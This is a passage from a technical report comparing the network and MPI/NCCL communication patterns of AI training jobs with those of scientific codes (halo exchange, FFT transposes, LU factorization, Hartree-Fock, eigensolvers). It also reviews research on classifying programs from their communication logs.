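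Timing doesn't help an observer distinguish the small job from a simulation, because the job's traffic is just as regular. If each micro-batch is one sequence of 4,096 tokens, a pipeline message is 34 MB, and each server in the middle of the chain sends about 270 MB in each direction every 54 milliseconds. At the reference job's speed per GPU, a training step lasts 13 seconds, and its end appears on the network only as a pause of perhaps 0.2 seconds while the pipeline empties and refills.

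### Why the published shares differ

Wang and colleagues report that more than 99 percent of GPU pairs exchange no data during training of GPT models with 146 billion to 1 trillion parameters, on up to 3,072 GPUs. This sparsity mostly reflects the size of the job, so it does little to distinguish training from simulation. In a halo exchange on 3,072 ranks with six neighbors each, 99.8 percent of pairs would also exchange no data.

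The shares of bytes vary more. *UB-Mesh* (Liao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) adds figures for a mixture-of-experts model with 2 trillion parameters at Huawei. The table compares these with figures from three other sources and includes traffic both within and between servers. A dash means the source gives no separate figure or the category doesn't apply.

| Source | Model | Tensor | Data | Pipeline | Other |
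|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | GPT, 146 billion to 1 trillion parameters | over 75% | – | – | – |
| *Analyzing Communication Predictability in LLM Training* | GPT, 39 to 145 billion | over 99% | – | – | – |
| *MonkeyTree* | Llama 3, 70 billion | 97.6% | 2.3% | 0.13% | – |
| *MonkeyTree* | GPT-3, 175 billion | 96.9% | 3.0% | 0.10% | – |
| Liao and colleagues | Mixture of experts, 2 trillion | 52.9% | 1.3% | 0.14% | sequence 44.1%, expert 1.5% |

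Only some of these figures were measured. Wang and colleagues computed theirs from the model settings, and Liao and colleagues describe theirs as an analysis. The figure of more than 99 percent comes from real runs, but their setup raised the share of tensor traffic. They used at most two copies of the model, so each copy processed many tokens per step. With only two copies, a ring all-reduce also sends each gradient byte once, rather than nearly twice as in a large group.

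The Huawei figures look different mainly because that job also splits its sequences. Tensor and sequence traffic together make up 97 percent of its traffic. Expert traffic accounts for few of the bytes but many of the operations. The job makes 4,992 all-to-all transfers of 10.5 MB each, the same number as its tensor all-reduces, which are 360 MB each. It makes only 64 gradient transfers, but these are the largest, at 712 MB each.

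Between servers, however, most traffic comes from the gradient sum. In the *MonkeyTree* breakdown, tensor traffic stays inside the servers, and the gradient sum accounts for about 95 percent of the rest for Llama 3 and 97 percent for GPT-3. The paper's text gives the ratio of gradient to pipeline traffic as 7.5 for Llama 3 and 29.4 for GPT-3. But its table lists 840 GB of gradient traffic and 48 GB of pipeline traffic for Llama 3, a ratio of 17.5, so 7.5 is probably a misprint. The 840 GB also agrees with the ring formula for 128 GPUs, four copies and 2 bytes per gradient number.

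Wang and colleagues found a similar drop in traffic outside the server. For their 1-trillion-parameter model, traffic between GPUs was about 300 GB inside a server and about 6 GB across the network. All network traffic ran between GPUs at the same position in their servers, a set that engineers call a rail. With eight GPUs per server, the lines in the matrix are therefore at multiples of eight. A simulation can also have such lines if its grid is eight blocks wide.

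The low data-parallel percentages in the table are therefore misleading for someone watching the switches of a large job, because the gradient sum can be 2 or 3 percent of all bytes and still make up nearly all the traffic that crosses the network.

### Neural networks that exchange halos

Some neural networks perform halo exchange in the full sense. Their input is an image, a weather map or a simulation grid, and a single example can be too large for one GPU. Adams and colleagues at NVIDIA split such examples by region and call this domain parallelism, after the technique in simulation.

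Adams and colleagues illustrate the need for domain parallelism with 20 simple layers that have 1,024 features per point. The weights take up 80 MB whatever the input size. The activations that the GPU must keep for the backward pass take up 20 MB for a line of 256 points, but 1.3 TB for a cube of 256 points a side. They recommend domain parallelism only when a single example doesn't fit in GPU memory, because they say splitting by examples is almost always faster. Jobs that use domain parallelism should therefore remain a minority.

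Convolutional networks are the simplest case. A convolution computes each output from a small square of inputs, much as a stencil does. In *Improving Strong-Scaling of CNN Training by Exploiting Finer-Grained Parallelism* (2019), Dryden, Maruyama and colleagues cut images into blocks and exchanged the rows or columns at the edges. A 3 by 3 filter needs one row from the neighbor, a 7 by 7 filter needs three, and a 1 by 1 filter needs none. The backward pass has its own halo exchange, and an all-reduce then completes the weight gradients.

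The largest images came from a fluid simulation and had 2,048 by 2,048 points with 18 numbers each. At 4 bytes per number, one row of the input is 147 KB. The network had about 30 convolutional layers, which implies about 60 halo exchanges per step. A step with two GPUs per image took 0.25 seconds, so there was about one exchange every 4 milliseconds, close to the pace of the reference simulation.

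*GSPMD* (2021) describes a compiler for neural networks that automatically inserts halo exchanges when it splits a convolution, so the user's code need not mention them. The compiler implements these exchanges with an operation called CollectivePermute.

Barwey, Patel and colleagues (2024) describe the closest match to a simulation in *Scalable and Consistent Graph Neural Networks for Distributed Mesh-based Data-driven Modeling*. They trained a network on the mesh of NekRS, a fluid simulation code, and divided the mesh among GPUs exactly as NekRS does. In a run on 2,048 ranks of the Frontier supercomputer, each rank had 11 neighbors and 57,600 halo points. The larger of their two models stores 32 numbers per point and exchanges halos eight times per training step, once for each of its four layers in the forward pass and again in the backward pass.

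At 4 bytes per number, each exchange moves 7.4 MB per rank, or 59 MB per step, compared with 63 MB for the reference simulation. The model has 91,459 parameters, so its gradient is 0.37 MB and a ring all-reduce sends about 0.73 MB per rank. The halo traffic is 80 times larger. A test for large all-reduces or for a high all-reduce share of bytes would miss this job.

The fastest version calls all-to-all but supplies empty buffers for ranks that aren't neighbors, and the library skips those transfers. Its library log could therefore also mislead, because it shows a collective among all ranks while the network carries messages only between neighbors.

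Training a weather model can produce both halo exchange and all-reduce traffic. *Skillful Thunderstorm Forecasts Learned Directly from Observations* (Pathak, Abbas et al., 2026) presents StormScope, which predicts storms over the United States from satellite, radar and lightning data. Adams and colleagues trained a version with 195 million parameters on 32 GPUs, arranged as 16 pairs that each split one map. If both GPUs in a pair are in the same server, the halo exchange stays inside that server, but the all-reduce still crosses network switches to sum the gradients, which take up 390 MB at 2 bytes per number or 780 MB at 4.

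Other weather models split the map further. *Towards Scaling Law Analysis For Spatiotemporal Weather Data* (2026) divides the globe among GPUs by latitude and longitude. Its model applies attention within small windows of the map and shifts the windows between layers, so the GPUs exchange halos and also move data around the grid to match the new windows. *AERIS* (2025) assigns whole windows to GPUs and avoids halo exchange. A weather model's traffic may therefore resemble a simulation's or not, depending on how its developers divided the map.

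### Where the gradient sum stays visible

A job that trains more than one copy of the model still sums gradients across the copies when it uses pipeline, tensor or sequence parallelism, but these methods make the sum smaller for each GPU. In the 32-GPU job, an observer who estimated the parameter count from one GPU's gradient traffic would get 875 million and would have to multiply by eight to get the model's size.

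Expert parallelism can reduce the amount of gradient data that needs an all-reduce. In the 128-expert model that Wang and colleagues describe, each GPU holds the only copy of a different expert's weights, so only the gradients of the shared layers need an all-reduce. The all-reduce traffic can therefore be used to estimate the size of those layers, but not of the whole model.

A job that trains a single copy of the model has no data-parallel sum. The 145-billion-parameter run in *Analyzing Communication Predictability in LLM Training* trained one copy on 64 GPUs, using eight pipeline stages and tensor groups of eight. Much larger jobs normally train many copies because adding pipeline stages increases idle time.

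Whether the gradient sum crosses the network depends on where the model's copies are. When tensor groups fill whole servers, as in the *MonkeyTree* examples, the sum has to cross the network and dominates the traffic there. Faster links inside each machine can carry most of it instead. Wang and colleagues calculated that a 1-trillion-parameter model on 16 machines, each connecting 256 GPUs internally, would keep 98 percent of its all-reduce traffic off the network by summing inside each machine first. Synchronizing the copies only rarely also weakens the sum's regular pattern in the traffic.

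Spatial splitting also keeps the gradient sum, because GPUs that process different regions share the same weights. *4D Parallelism Unlocks Exascale Bayesian Neural Networks for High-Fidelity Atmospheric Modeling* (2026), which splits each input by region and by channel, still uses all-reduces to synchronize gradients. The gradient sum would be easy to find in StormScope's traffic. For the mesh network on Frontier, it is only about 1 percent of the traffic, and the best evidence of training in the network data would be a 0.37 MB all-reduce once per step.

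## Simulation traffic that is not halo exchange

Halo exchange is enough when each point depends only on the points around it. Some simulation methods combine values from the whole domain at every step, so the ranks must exchange most of their data instead of a thin layer at the edges. These methods can generate as much traffic as training does, and some of that traffic consists of large sums over all ranks.

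### Transposes in a parallel Fourier transform

A Fourier transform rewrites a field, such as the velocity of a fluid, as a sum of waves. Derivatives are easy to compute in this form because each one becomes a multiplication. But the strength of each wave depends on every grid point, so a rank can't compute it from only its own region and a halo.

Programs compute Fourier transforms efficiently with the fast Fourier transform, or FFT. In three dimensions, they transform all lines of points along x, then along y, then along z. A rank needs a whole line in its memory to transform it, but when a grid is spread over many ranks, the lines in at least one direction are split between them. The ranks therefore rearrange the data between stages in an all-to-all exchange called a transpose.

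*DaggerFFT* (2026), a paper on FFT software for the Julia programming language, describes two layouts. With slabs, each rank has complete planes, so it can transform two directions by itself and needs one transpose among all ranks before transforming the third. With pencils, each rank has complete lines in only one direction, and the ranks form a grid of rows and columns. A transpose within each row precedes the transform in the second direction, and another within each column precedes the third. Slabs need one fewer transpose, but a cube with N points per side has only N planes. Bauman, Chen and colleagues point out in *Experiences Readying Applications for Exascale* (2023) that slabs can therefore use at most N ranks, while pencils can use up to N².

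Suppose 1,024 GPUs in a 32 by 32 grid transform a cube of 4,096 points a side, with a 16-byte complex number at each point. Each GPU has a pencil of 4,096 by 128 by 128 points, or 1.07 GB. For the row transpose, it cuts the pencil into 32 equal pieces of 33.6 MB, keeps one and sends one to each of the 31 other GPUs in its row, about 1.04 GB in total. The column transpose sends the same amount to 31 different GPUs. With slabs, each GPU would send about 1.05 MB to each of the 1,023 others in a single transpose. A halo exchange on the same cube, cut into 1,024 blocks, would send only about 17 MB per GPU.

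A GPU that holds V bytes in a group of g GPUs sends (g − 1)/g × V bytes per transpose. A reduce-scatter of a gradient follows the same formula, with the gradient's size in place of V. But doubling the number of GPUs halves V and leaves the gradient's size unchanged.

For 16 ranks in a 4 by 4 grid, numbered row by row, the communication matrix looks like this, with R for row transposes and C for column transposes:

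```
. R R R C . . . C . . . C . . .
R . R R . C . . . C . . . C . .
R R . R . . C . . . C . . . C .
R R R . . . . C . . . C . . . C
C . . . . R R R C . . . C . . .
. C . . R . R R . C . . . C . .
. . C . R R . R . . C . . . C .
. . . C R R R . . . . C . . . C
C . . . C . . . . R R R C . . .
. C . . . C . . R . R R . C . .
. . C . . . C . R R . R . . C .
. . . C . . . C R R R . . . . C
C . . . C . . . C . . . . R R R
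. C . . . C . . . C . . R . R R
. . C . . . C . . . C . R R . R
. . . C . . . C . . . C R R R .
```

In the example with 1,024 GPUs, each GPU has 62 partners, and 94 percent of the matrix is empty.

### A turbulence simulation beside the reference training job

Turbulence researchers use FFTs on the largest machines. *GPU-enabled extreme-scale turbulence simulations* (Yeung, Ravikumar and colleagues, 2024) describes a code that has simulated 35 trillion grid points on Frontier. In each time step, the code makes 16 all-to-all calls within rows and 14 within columns. In the runs that just fit in memory, each call handles 4.3 GB per rank, including the share that the rank keeps.

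One of their runs used the same layout as the two reference jobs, with 64 ranks on eight servers. Each of Frontier's GPUs has two halves that software treats as separate GPUs, and each half ran one rank. The grid has 4,096 points a side, and the ranks form rows of 2 and columns of 32. The step time in the table is measured, and the byte counts are calculated from the number and size of the calls.

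| | Turbulence simulation | Reference training job |
|---|---|---|
| Length of a step | 10.7 s | 6.6 s |
| Sent per GPU per step | 93 GB | 27.6 GB |
| Part of this that leaves the server | 53 GB | 3.5 GB |
| Average rate per GPU | 8.7 GB/s | 4.2 GB/s |
| Large collective calls per step | 30 | about 560 |
| Servers each server sends to | 7 | 1 |

The reference training job sent more than 400 times as many bytes per step as the reference simulation. The turbulence simulation, however, takes longer steps than the training job and sends more data in each. A rule that treats many gigabytes per step as a sign of training would therefore wrongly flag the turbulence simulation.

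Each server's communication partners are a better guide. Each column group has members on all eight servers, so every server sends equal amounts to the seven others, whereas in a ring all-reduce each server sends everything to one other. A library log is better still, since it would show large all-to-alls and no large all-reduces, reduce-scatters or all-gathers. If the log covers all the calls, that almost completely rules out ordinary data-parallel training.

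Individual message sizes are a weak signature of this traffic. When Yeung and colleagues used slabs and increased the number of ranks from 64 to 32,768 along with the grid, each call still handled 4.3 GB per rank, but the piece for each partner shrank from 67 MB to 131 KB. The number of calls can also change, because the user can send up to four variables together. This reduces the 14 column calls to four without changing the total number of bytes sent.

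The timing of the traffic is less regular than its volume. On 8,192 servers, step times varied by as much as 3 to 5 seconds when the code sent one variable at a time, and by less than 0.1 seconds when it sent four. Yeung and colleagues attribute such variation to small messages and to competition with other jobs for the network. Irregular timing is therefore not evidence against a simulation, even one that does the same work at every step.

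### Other programs that use transposes

Some codes combine transposes with halo exchange. *A pencil-distributed finite-difference solver for extreme-scale calculations of turbulent wall flows* (2025) describes a fluid code that uses stencils but must also solve an equation whose solution depends on the whole domain. The code transposes its data to apply FFTs along x and y and a different solver along z, then reverses the transposes to restore the original layout. Its traffic therefore contains both neighbor messages and all-to-alls.

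Plane-wave codes calculate how electrons behave in molecules and materials, using waves to describe them. These codes are common. Kamil and colleagues cite an older analysis in which density functional theory codes, the family that includes PARATEC, made up more than three quarters of the materials science workload at an American computing center. PARATEC's first transpose sent messages of about 32 KB between all pairs of ranks, while its second sent messages only between ranks with nearby numbers.

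GPU versions can also send small messages. *Flexible Multi-Dimensional FFTs for Plane Wave Density Functional Theory Codes* (2024) tests transforms of a cube with 256 points a side in a study that uses up to 1,024 GPUs. If 1,024 GPUs in a 32 by 32 grid shared one such cube at 16 bytes per point, each would hold 262 KB and send 8 KB to each partner. The program can also batch several cubes, which could make the messages larger. A cutoff based on message size would have to cover messages from 8 KB to the 2 GB pieces in Yeung and colleagues' two-rank rows.

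Molecular dynamics programs need FFTs because electric forces reach much farther than the cutoff for short-range forces. Particle mesh Ewald spreads the charges over a grid and computes their long-range effect with FFTs. *GROMACS on AMD GPU-Based HPC Platforms* (2024) notes that this takes several 3D FFTs per time step and that even small transforms have to run efficiently across ranks. According to Doijade and colleagues, GROMACS reserves some ranks for this work while the rest compute short-range forces and move the atoms. A complete communication matrix should therefore have a dense block for the FFT ranks and halo lines for the others, unlike that of data-parallel training, which does not divide its ranks by task.

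GROMACS's FFT transposes may not appear in an MPI or NCCL log, because on NVIDIA machines it can use cuFFTMp, an FFT library built on NVSHMEM. Even when a code uses MPI, its log may contain point-to-point messages rather than a collective. The materials code in *Accelerating phase-field simulations on exascale computing systems for faster-than-real-time precipitate aging predictions* used both an all-to-all and a series of point-to-point messages to rearrange its data.

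### Transposes and expert traffic

Expert-parallel training is the hardest kind of training to distinguish from an FFT code, because both send large all-to-alls at every step. The usual way to distinguish them is by message size, which is fixed in an FFT transpose but varies with the input in expert traffic.

A transpose can also send pieces of unequal size, though. *Configurable Non-uniform All-to-all Algorithms* (2024) explains that a widely used FFT library does this when the grid doesn't divide evenly among the ranks. In one of the paper's tests, each rank filled only about 78 percent of its blocks. Unequal pieces therefore don't prove that a job is training. An observer should compare how much one rank sends to another in successive steps. In an FFT code with a fixed grid, that amount stays the same from step to step, even if other pairs exchange different amounts.

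Compression could weaken this test. *Toward GPU-Resident Climate Models* (2026) studies a transform that climate models use on the sphere, with one all-to-all among rows of ranks and another among columns, and examines lossy compression as a way to shorten these exchanges. If the compressed size depended on the weather in each region, message sizes would change from step to step, as they do in expert traffic. Conversely, expert traffic would have constant message sizes if the training software gave every expert a fixed number of places and padded the empty ones.

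There is little evidence on how much expert traffic varies. In the 1.3-billion-parameter model discussed earlier, it became more even over the first 500 steps, so traffic in a long-running job might vary less than in a new one. The traces that Shen and colleagues released include mixture-of-experts models on 64, 128 and 256 GPUs. Their validation runs recorded only two steps each, which is enough to test whether consecutive steps differ but too few to show a trend.

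The gradient sum is a more reliable difference. A mixture-of-experts job with several copies of its shared layers has to sum their gradients at every update, and a transform has no equivalent step. In a complete library log, this should be enough to tell the two apart in most cases. It is much less certain in flow records, where transfers look similar.

### One step of LU factorization

Dense solvers handle systems of equations in which every unknown can affect every other, so no unknown has a small set of neighbors. LU factorization factors the matrix of coefficients into a lower triangular matrix L and an upper triangular matrix U, which makes the unknowns easy to compute. The best-known program that does this is High-Performance Linpack (HPL), the benchmark used to rank the world's fastest supercomputers.

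The program cuts the matrix into square blocks and assigns them in turn to a P by Q grid of processes. Each process gets blocks from all parts of the matrix, so most still have work when only the lower right corner is left. ScaLAPACK, a long-established library for dense linear algebra, uses the same layout.

Chalmers, Kurzak and colleagues (2023), in *Optimizing High-Performance Linpack for Exascale Accelerated Architectures*, divide each step into four phases:

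1. Panel factorization. One column of processes factorizes the leftmost strip of the remaining matrix, called the panel. For each matrix column in the panel, these processes choose a row to divide by, called the pivot, in what amounts to a small all-reduce.
2. Broadcast. Each of these processes sends its piece of L to all the others in its row of the grid.
3. Row exchange. Within each column of the grid, the processes move the pivot rows to their new places. They use a scatter, in which one process sends a different piece to each of the others, and then an all-gather, which gives all of them their section of U.
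4. Update. Every process multiplies its pieces of L and U and subtracts the product from its part of the remaining matrix. This takes most of the arithmetic and no communication.

The next step repeats this on a matrix that is one strip narrower and shorter, and the next column of processes factorizes the panel.

*HPL and HPL-MxP at Exascale on Aurora* (Goto, Ibeid and colleagues, 2026) gives the settings of a run on 9,234 servers. The matrix had 28.8 million rows and the panels were 384 columns wide, so the factorization took 74,932 steps. The processes formed a grid of 162 by 342. The table gives approximate sizes calculated from these settings at 8 bytes per number.

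| Width of the remaining matrix | Piece of L per process | Piece of U per process | Arithmetic still to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 546 MB | 258 MB | 100% |
| Half | 273 MB | 129 MB | 12.5% |
| One tenth | 55 MB | 26 MB | 0.1% |
| One hundredth | 5.5 MB | 2.6 MB | 0.0001% |

The first messages are as large as many gradient buffers, but they shrink throughout the run, whereas the gradient of a model with a fixed set of weights stays the same size. Communication also grows relative to computation, because halving the width of the remaining matrix halves the data in a step but cuts the arithmetic to a quarter. Goto and colleagues observed this on Aurora, where matrix multiplication dominated the early steps and row exchange the late ones.

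How soon an observer would notice the messages shrinking depends on the record. At the speed Goto and colleagues report, the run would take about 4.4 hours. The messages shrink mostly near the end, and are still at 79 percent of their original size when half the arithmetic is finished. In a library log, the change would be visible almost at once, because each process's piece of L shrinks by exactly one block, or 1.2 MB, every 162 steps, which is roughly every 100 seconds at the start. A port counter would instead show the average rate rising by about 9 percent in the first hour, a less obvious change, because the steps get shorter faster than the messages get smaller.

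A complete log of a factorization is therefore very hard to confuse with steady training, but a few minutes of port counters could fit either. A program that solves one system after another would produce a sawtooth pattern, in which sizes shrink and then jump back. The jumps would be easier to notice than the slow decline.

Two other signs of LU, the all-reduces from pivot searches and the number format, are less dependable. The pivot searches require one small all-reduce per matrix column, or 28.8 million in the Aurora run. But Goto and colleagues replaced some of these with point-to-point messages because a delay on one rank could stall a whole column of processes. HPL-MxP, a version of the benchmark that does most of its arithmetic in lower precision, has no pivot searches. It also stores the matrix in a 2-byte number format common in training, though its messages still shrink.

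### Process grids and tensor-parallel groups

Training jobs that combine tensor and data parallelism also arrange GPUs in a grid, with tensor groups as the rows and data groups as the columns. Training, FFTs and dense solvers can therefore all produce communication matrices with blocks along the diagonal and lines at regular distances from it. Kamil and colleagues found that the number of partners in SuperLU grows with the square root of the number of ranks. The 30 partners on 256 processors match a 16 by 16 grid, where each rank has 15 partners in its row and 15 in its column.

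Yeung and colleagues recommend rows that fit inside one server, so that half of the transposes use its faster links. Engineers place tensor-parallel groups inside servers for the same reason. In both cases, switch records would mostly contain traffic between servers, which for the transposes is the column traffic.

The balance between row and column traffic is more informative, but it is weak evidence on its own. In a pencil FFT, the two transposes handle the same amount of data, and in the first step of the Aurora run the row pieces are about twice the size of the column pieces. In the 32-GPU training job described earlier, tensor traffic was about 100 times the gradient traffic, but the ratio fell to about 2 when the same split ran on 1,024 GPUs.

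Group size is more useful for telling LU from tensor parallelism. In a process grid of 162 by 342, every group is too large to fit in a server, and tensor parallelism across that many GPUs would usually be too slow. Another difference is that in LU the column of processes that broadcasts the panel changes at every step, whereas all members of a tensor group take part in every sum in the same way. An observer would need a record of individual transfers to see this rotation, since totals over a long run would average it out.

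### Matrices that every rank copies and sums

Quantum chemistry, a plausible source of the large all-reduces on Mira, produces the simulation traffic that most closely matches data-parallel training. In the Hartree-Fock method, each electron moves in the average field of the others, and a table called the Fock matrix describes that field. Building the matrix requires computing a huge number of separate integrals. *An efficient MPI/OpenMP parallelization of the Hartree-Fock method* (2017) describes a version in which each rank computes some of the integrals and adds their contributions to its own full-size copy of the matrix. The ranks then sum the copies, use the result to improve their estimate of where the electrons are, and repeat the process.

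The communication is the same as in plain data parallelism, except that the ranks divide up integrals instead of training examples and sum the Fock matrix instead of the gradient. A Fock matrix as large as the reference training job's 14 GB gradient would have about 42,000 rows and 42,000 columns of 8-byte numbers, and every rank would need enough memory for a full copy.

Neither a communication matrix nor a byte count can distinguish Hartree-Fock calculations from AI training. A single large sum per repetition, instead of hundreds of 25 MB buckets, would suggest chemistry, but some training software also sends its gradients in one message. The number of repetitions is more useful, because a Hartree-Fock calculation for one arrangement of atoms typically finishes after tens of rounds, while training continues for thousands of steps. However, a program that moves the atoms and recalculates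 can also run for thousands of rounds.

The number format is probably the best clue. MPI and NCCL calls both specify it, so a tool that intercepts them could record it. Quantum chemistry codes normally sum 8-byte numbers, and training software uses 2 or 4 bytes. This works only for some simulations, since the turbulence code of Yeung and colleagues also uses 4-byte numbers. Flow records and port counters don't include the format, so an observer with only network data could easily mistake such a job for training.

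It is unclear how often large GPU machines now run this kind of calculation. Bauman and colleagues report that the developers of GAMESS, a widely used chemistry program, prepared for Frontier by extending methods that split a molecule into fragments. GAMESS can compute the fragments independently, which should reduce the need for one huge matrix on every rank.

### Scientific libraries that call NCCL

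NCCL is only a weak sign of training because several scientific programs also use it. *Simulation of Nonlinear Signal Propagation in Multimode Fibers on Multi-GPU Systems* (2019) describes a simulation of light in optical fibers that uses NCCL's all-gather to collect data from all GPUs. Chalmers and colleagues mention a version of HPL that communicates through NCCL. NVIDIA has also adapted HPCG, a conjugate gradient benchmark, and *Every Microsecond Matters* (2026) states that the NCCL version of HPCG uses only point-to-point communication. HPCG's dot products still need sums over all ranks, presumably through MPI, so the NCCL log would show neighbor traffic and no all-reduce.

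Dense eigenvalue solvers are harder to distinguish from training. They find the natural modes of a large matrix, such as the allowed states of electrons in a material. *Every Microsecond Matters* tests NCCL with a solver from NVIDIA's cuSOLVERMp library on matrices with up to 65,536 rows. *Advancing the distributed Multi-GPU ChASE library through algorithm optimization and NCCL library* (2023) describes another, which replaced MPI with NCCL for its collectives. The solver can handle matrices with about a million rows and ran on 3,600 GPUs.

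ChASE repeatedly multiplies its matrix by a block of vectors. On a process grid, each GPU can multiply its own tile of the matrix, and an all-reduce along each row of the grid then adds up the partial results. Tensor parallelism does the same with a layer's weights and a batch of tokens. For a ChASE matrix with a million rows, a 60 by 60 grid and 1,000 vectors of 8-byte numbers, each all-reduce would handle 133 MB. An NCCL log of such a job would contain a long series of large, equal all-reduces within fixed groups.

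The groups of 60 would be unusually large for tensor parallelism, and the 8-byte numbers would be very unusual in training. A solver that drops vectors once they are accurate enough would also send smaller buffers over time. But an analyst who knew only the library, the operation and typical buffer sizes would probably classify the job as training.

The choice of library is still some evidence of whether a job is AI training or simulation. *Every Microsecond Matters* reports that GROMACS, LAMMPS and many other production codes on GPUs still use MPI, and that QMCPACK, a quantum simulation code, supports NCCL for only one of its methods. It also predicts that more scientific codes will adopt NCCL, which would make NCCL use weaker evidence of training.

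## Classifying scientific codes from MPI communication records

A person could tell a halo exchange from an LU factorization by looking at their MPI profiles, but a computing center with hundreds of programs needs software to do this. Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the University of California, Davis, worked on such software from 2010, in a project on detecting intruders on supercomputers. Berkeley Lab's *A Mathematical and Data-Driven Approach to Intrusion Detection for High-Performance Computing* states the project's premise that supercomputer users behave in a narrower range of ways than general internet users, so misuse should be easier to notice.

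### Peisert's first experiments

Peisert trained software on IPM profiles of ten runs, nine on 64 processors and one on 256. Peisert then tested whether it could identify other runs, all on 256 processors.

In the first experiment, each rank was a separate example with six features, including its rank number, its share of possible partners and its ratio of point-to-point to collective communication. The results were poor in most cases, although two of the four learning methods assigned nearly all ranks of the GTC runs to the right program. None of the four recognized any rank of Cactus, the astrophysics code. For three of the methods, most of the misidentified programs were labeled MHD2D, a code for magnetized fluids. MHD2D was the only program with a 256-processor run in the training set, so the methods may have learned the size of the job instead of its communication pattern.

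The second experiment treated each run as one example with twelve features, mostly averages over all ranks and values for ranks 0 and 1. Two of the methods now identified eight of the nine runs whose programs had training data. Peisert's explanation is that rank 0 usually coordinates the others and rank 1 is typical of the rest, so data from more ranks adds little and obscures rank 0. The test was small, though, and three of the nine runs were the same program, GTC, with different settings. Peisert called for tens or even hundreds of sets of logs to validate the technique.

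### Computational dwarfs

An observer may need to identify only the type of algorithm a program uses, not the program itself. A computational dwarf is a class of programs that share a pattern of computation and communication, even if they use different languages or numerical methods. The first list, from 2004, had seven dwarfs: dense linear algebra, sparse linear algebra, structured grids, unstructured grids, spectral methods, n-body methods and Monte Carlo methods. Researchers at Berkeley later added six for computing outside science, such as graph traversal and finite state machines.

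Several dwarfs correspond to traffic described earlier. Structured grids produce halo exchange, spectral methods produce the transposes of Fourier transforms, and dense linear algebra includes LU factorization. Monte Carlo programs, which repeat independent random trials, communicate so little that they leave almost no pattern.

The thirteen dwarfs do not include neural network training. The arithmetic in neural network training is mostly dense linear algebra, but data-parallel training produces very different traffic from an LU factorization. A classifier that sorted jobs into dwarfs would therefore need a new class for training, with its own examples.

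### Comparing runs as graphs

*Network-Theoretic Classification of Parallel Computation Patterns* (Whalen, Engle and colleagues, 2012) represents each MPI log as a graph, with ranks as points and MPI calls as labelled arrows between them. The 328 logs came from 19 codes, run with different inputs, settings and numbers of ranks.

Simple graph statistics were unreliable. Two runs of the MADbench benchmark had similar distributions of connections per rank but differed greatly in centrality, which measures how many of the shortest paths between other ranks pass through a given rank.

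Two communication graphs match exactly if renumbering the ranks turns one into the other. This is impossible when the runs have different numbers of ranks, so the researchers checked whether the larger graph contained the smaller one. That check often fails too. A simulation cut into four slabs, with the first and last connected, forms a ring of four ranks. On eight ranks, the same program forms a ring of eight, which doesn't contain a ring of four. Input data can also change the graph. In the molecular dynamics program NAMD, for example, the pattern depends on how the molecules are arranged. Even one missing arrow can prevent a match, and in the worst case the comparison's running time grows with the factorial of the number of ranks.

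The researchers therefore tried two approximate methods. The first counts motifs, which are subgraphs of three or four ranks that occur more often than they do in randomized graphs. The arrows can have different colors for collectives, sends and receives to preserve some information about the calls. Two runs match if their motifs have similar distributions.

The second method does not use the graph and instead compares how often each rank calls each MPI function. Both methods use the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which compares two distributions by adding up the shares in each in a fixed order and finding the largest gap between the running totals. In one of the paper's examples, rank 1 of one program makes 15 send, 20 receive and 5 barrier calls, and rank 1 of another makes 18, 19 and 4.

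| | Sends | Sends and receives | All calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| First program, 40 calls | 37.5% | 87.5% | 100% |
| Second program, 41 calls | 43.9% | 90.2% | 100% |
| Gap, percentage points | 6.4 | 2.7 | 0 |

The largest gap is 6.4 percentage points. Chance could easily produce a gap that size when each rank makes only about 40 calls, so the ranks match. They would not match if each had made 2,000 calls with the same shares. Two runs count as the same program if about half of the ranks in the smaller run match their counterparts in the larger one.

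The test becomes stricter as runs get longer. For two runs with n calls each, the smallest gap that counts as significant at the 1 percent level is about 1.63 × √(2/n), or 36 percentage points for 40 calls and 5 points for 2,000. A rank in the reference simulation makes over 9 million sends, receives and all-reduces in an hour, so the threshold falls below a tenth of a point. Two long runs of the same program could then fail to match because one made slightly more progress checks.

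In the table, the true positive rate is the share of pairs from the same program that matched, and the false positive rate is the share of pairs from different programs that matched.

| Method | True positives | False positives | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact subgraph match | 26.6% | 0.0% | 18 minutes |
| Motifs of 3 ranks | 51–57% | 4–8% | hours |
| Motifs of 4 ranks | 78–79% | 2% | days |
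| Shares of MPI functions | 92.3% | 0.5% | under 2 minutes |

The best method uses neither communication partners nor message sizes. It presumably works because programmers choose different MPI functions, partly as a matter of style. One programmer may write a halo exchange with blocking sends and another with nonblocking sends, so the two programs would have different shares of calls to each function. The method's success is therefore good evidence that a center can recognize a program it has seen before, but much weaker evidence that it can recognize a type of algorithm.

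The rates are for pairs of runs, but a center would compare each new job with its whole collection. At a false positive rate of 0.5 percent, comparing a job with 328 logs would produce one or two wrong matches on average. A known program would also have several chances to match, one for each earlier run. Whalen and colleagues add that the method fails on programs with extremely varied patterns, such as general-purpose tools that do a different calculation for each user.

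### Labelling single log entries

Whalen, Peisert and Bishop (2012), in *Multiclass Classification of Distributed Memory Parallel Computations*, applied machine learning to a larger collection of 1,681 logs from 29 codes. The classifier has to identify the code from a single log entry with five features: the MPI operation, the sender, the partner, the number of bytes and the repeat count. For example, an entry might record that rank 1 made the same 599,136-byte send 26 times.

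The researchers tested three kinds of classifier:

- Naive Bayes treats the features as independent within each code. It can learn that a simulation often makes 8-byte calls and often makes all-reduces, but not that the 8-byte calls are the all-reduces.
- Tree-augmented naive Bayes adds the most informative links between pairs of features.
- A random forest combines the answers of many decision trees.

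They scored the classifiers by F1, which combines precision P, the share of entries given a code's label that really came from it, with recall R, the share of the code's entries that got the right label:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

The average scores were 80.7 percent for naive Bayes, 88.1 percent for tree-augmented naive Bayes and 88.3 percent for the random forest. The gap between the two Bayes classifiers suggests that combinations of features matter. The random forest scored 97.6 percent on GTC but only 72.8 percent on PARATEC, the plane-wave materials code.

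PARATEC was the hardest code to classify, with a recall of 63.1 percent. Of the entries it missed, the software labeled 11 percent as VASP, another materials code, and 11 percent as linear algebra in two other programs. According to Whalen and colleagues, most errors in the whole collection were between codes of the same dwarf or codes that share a library for Fourier transforms or linear algebra. They therefore expect much better results from a classifier that identifies only the dwarf, but they did not test one.

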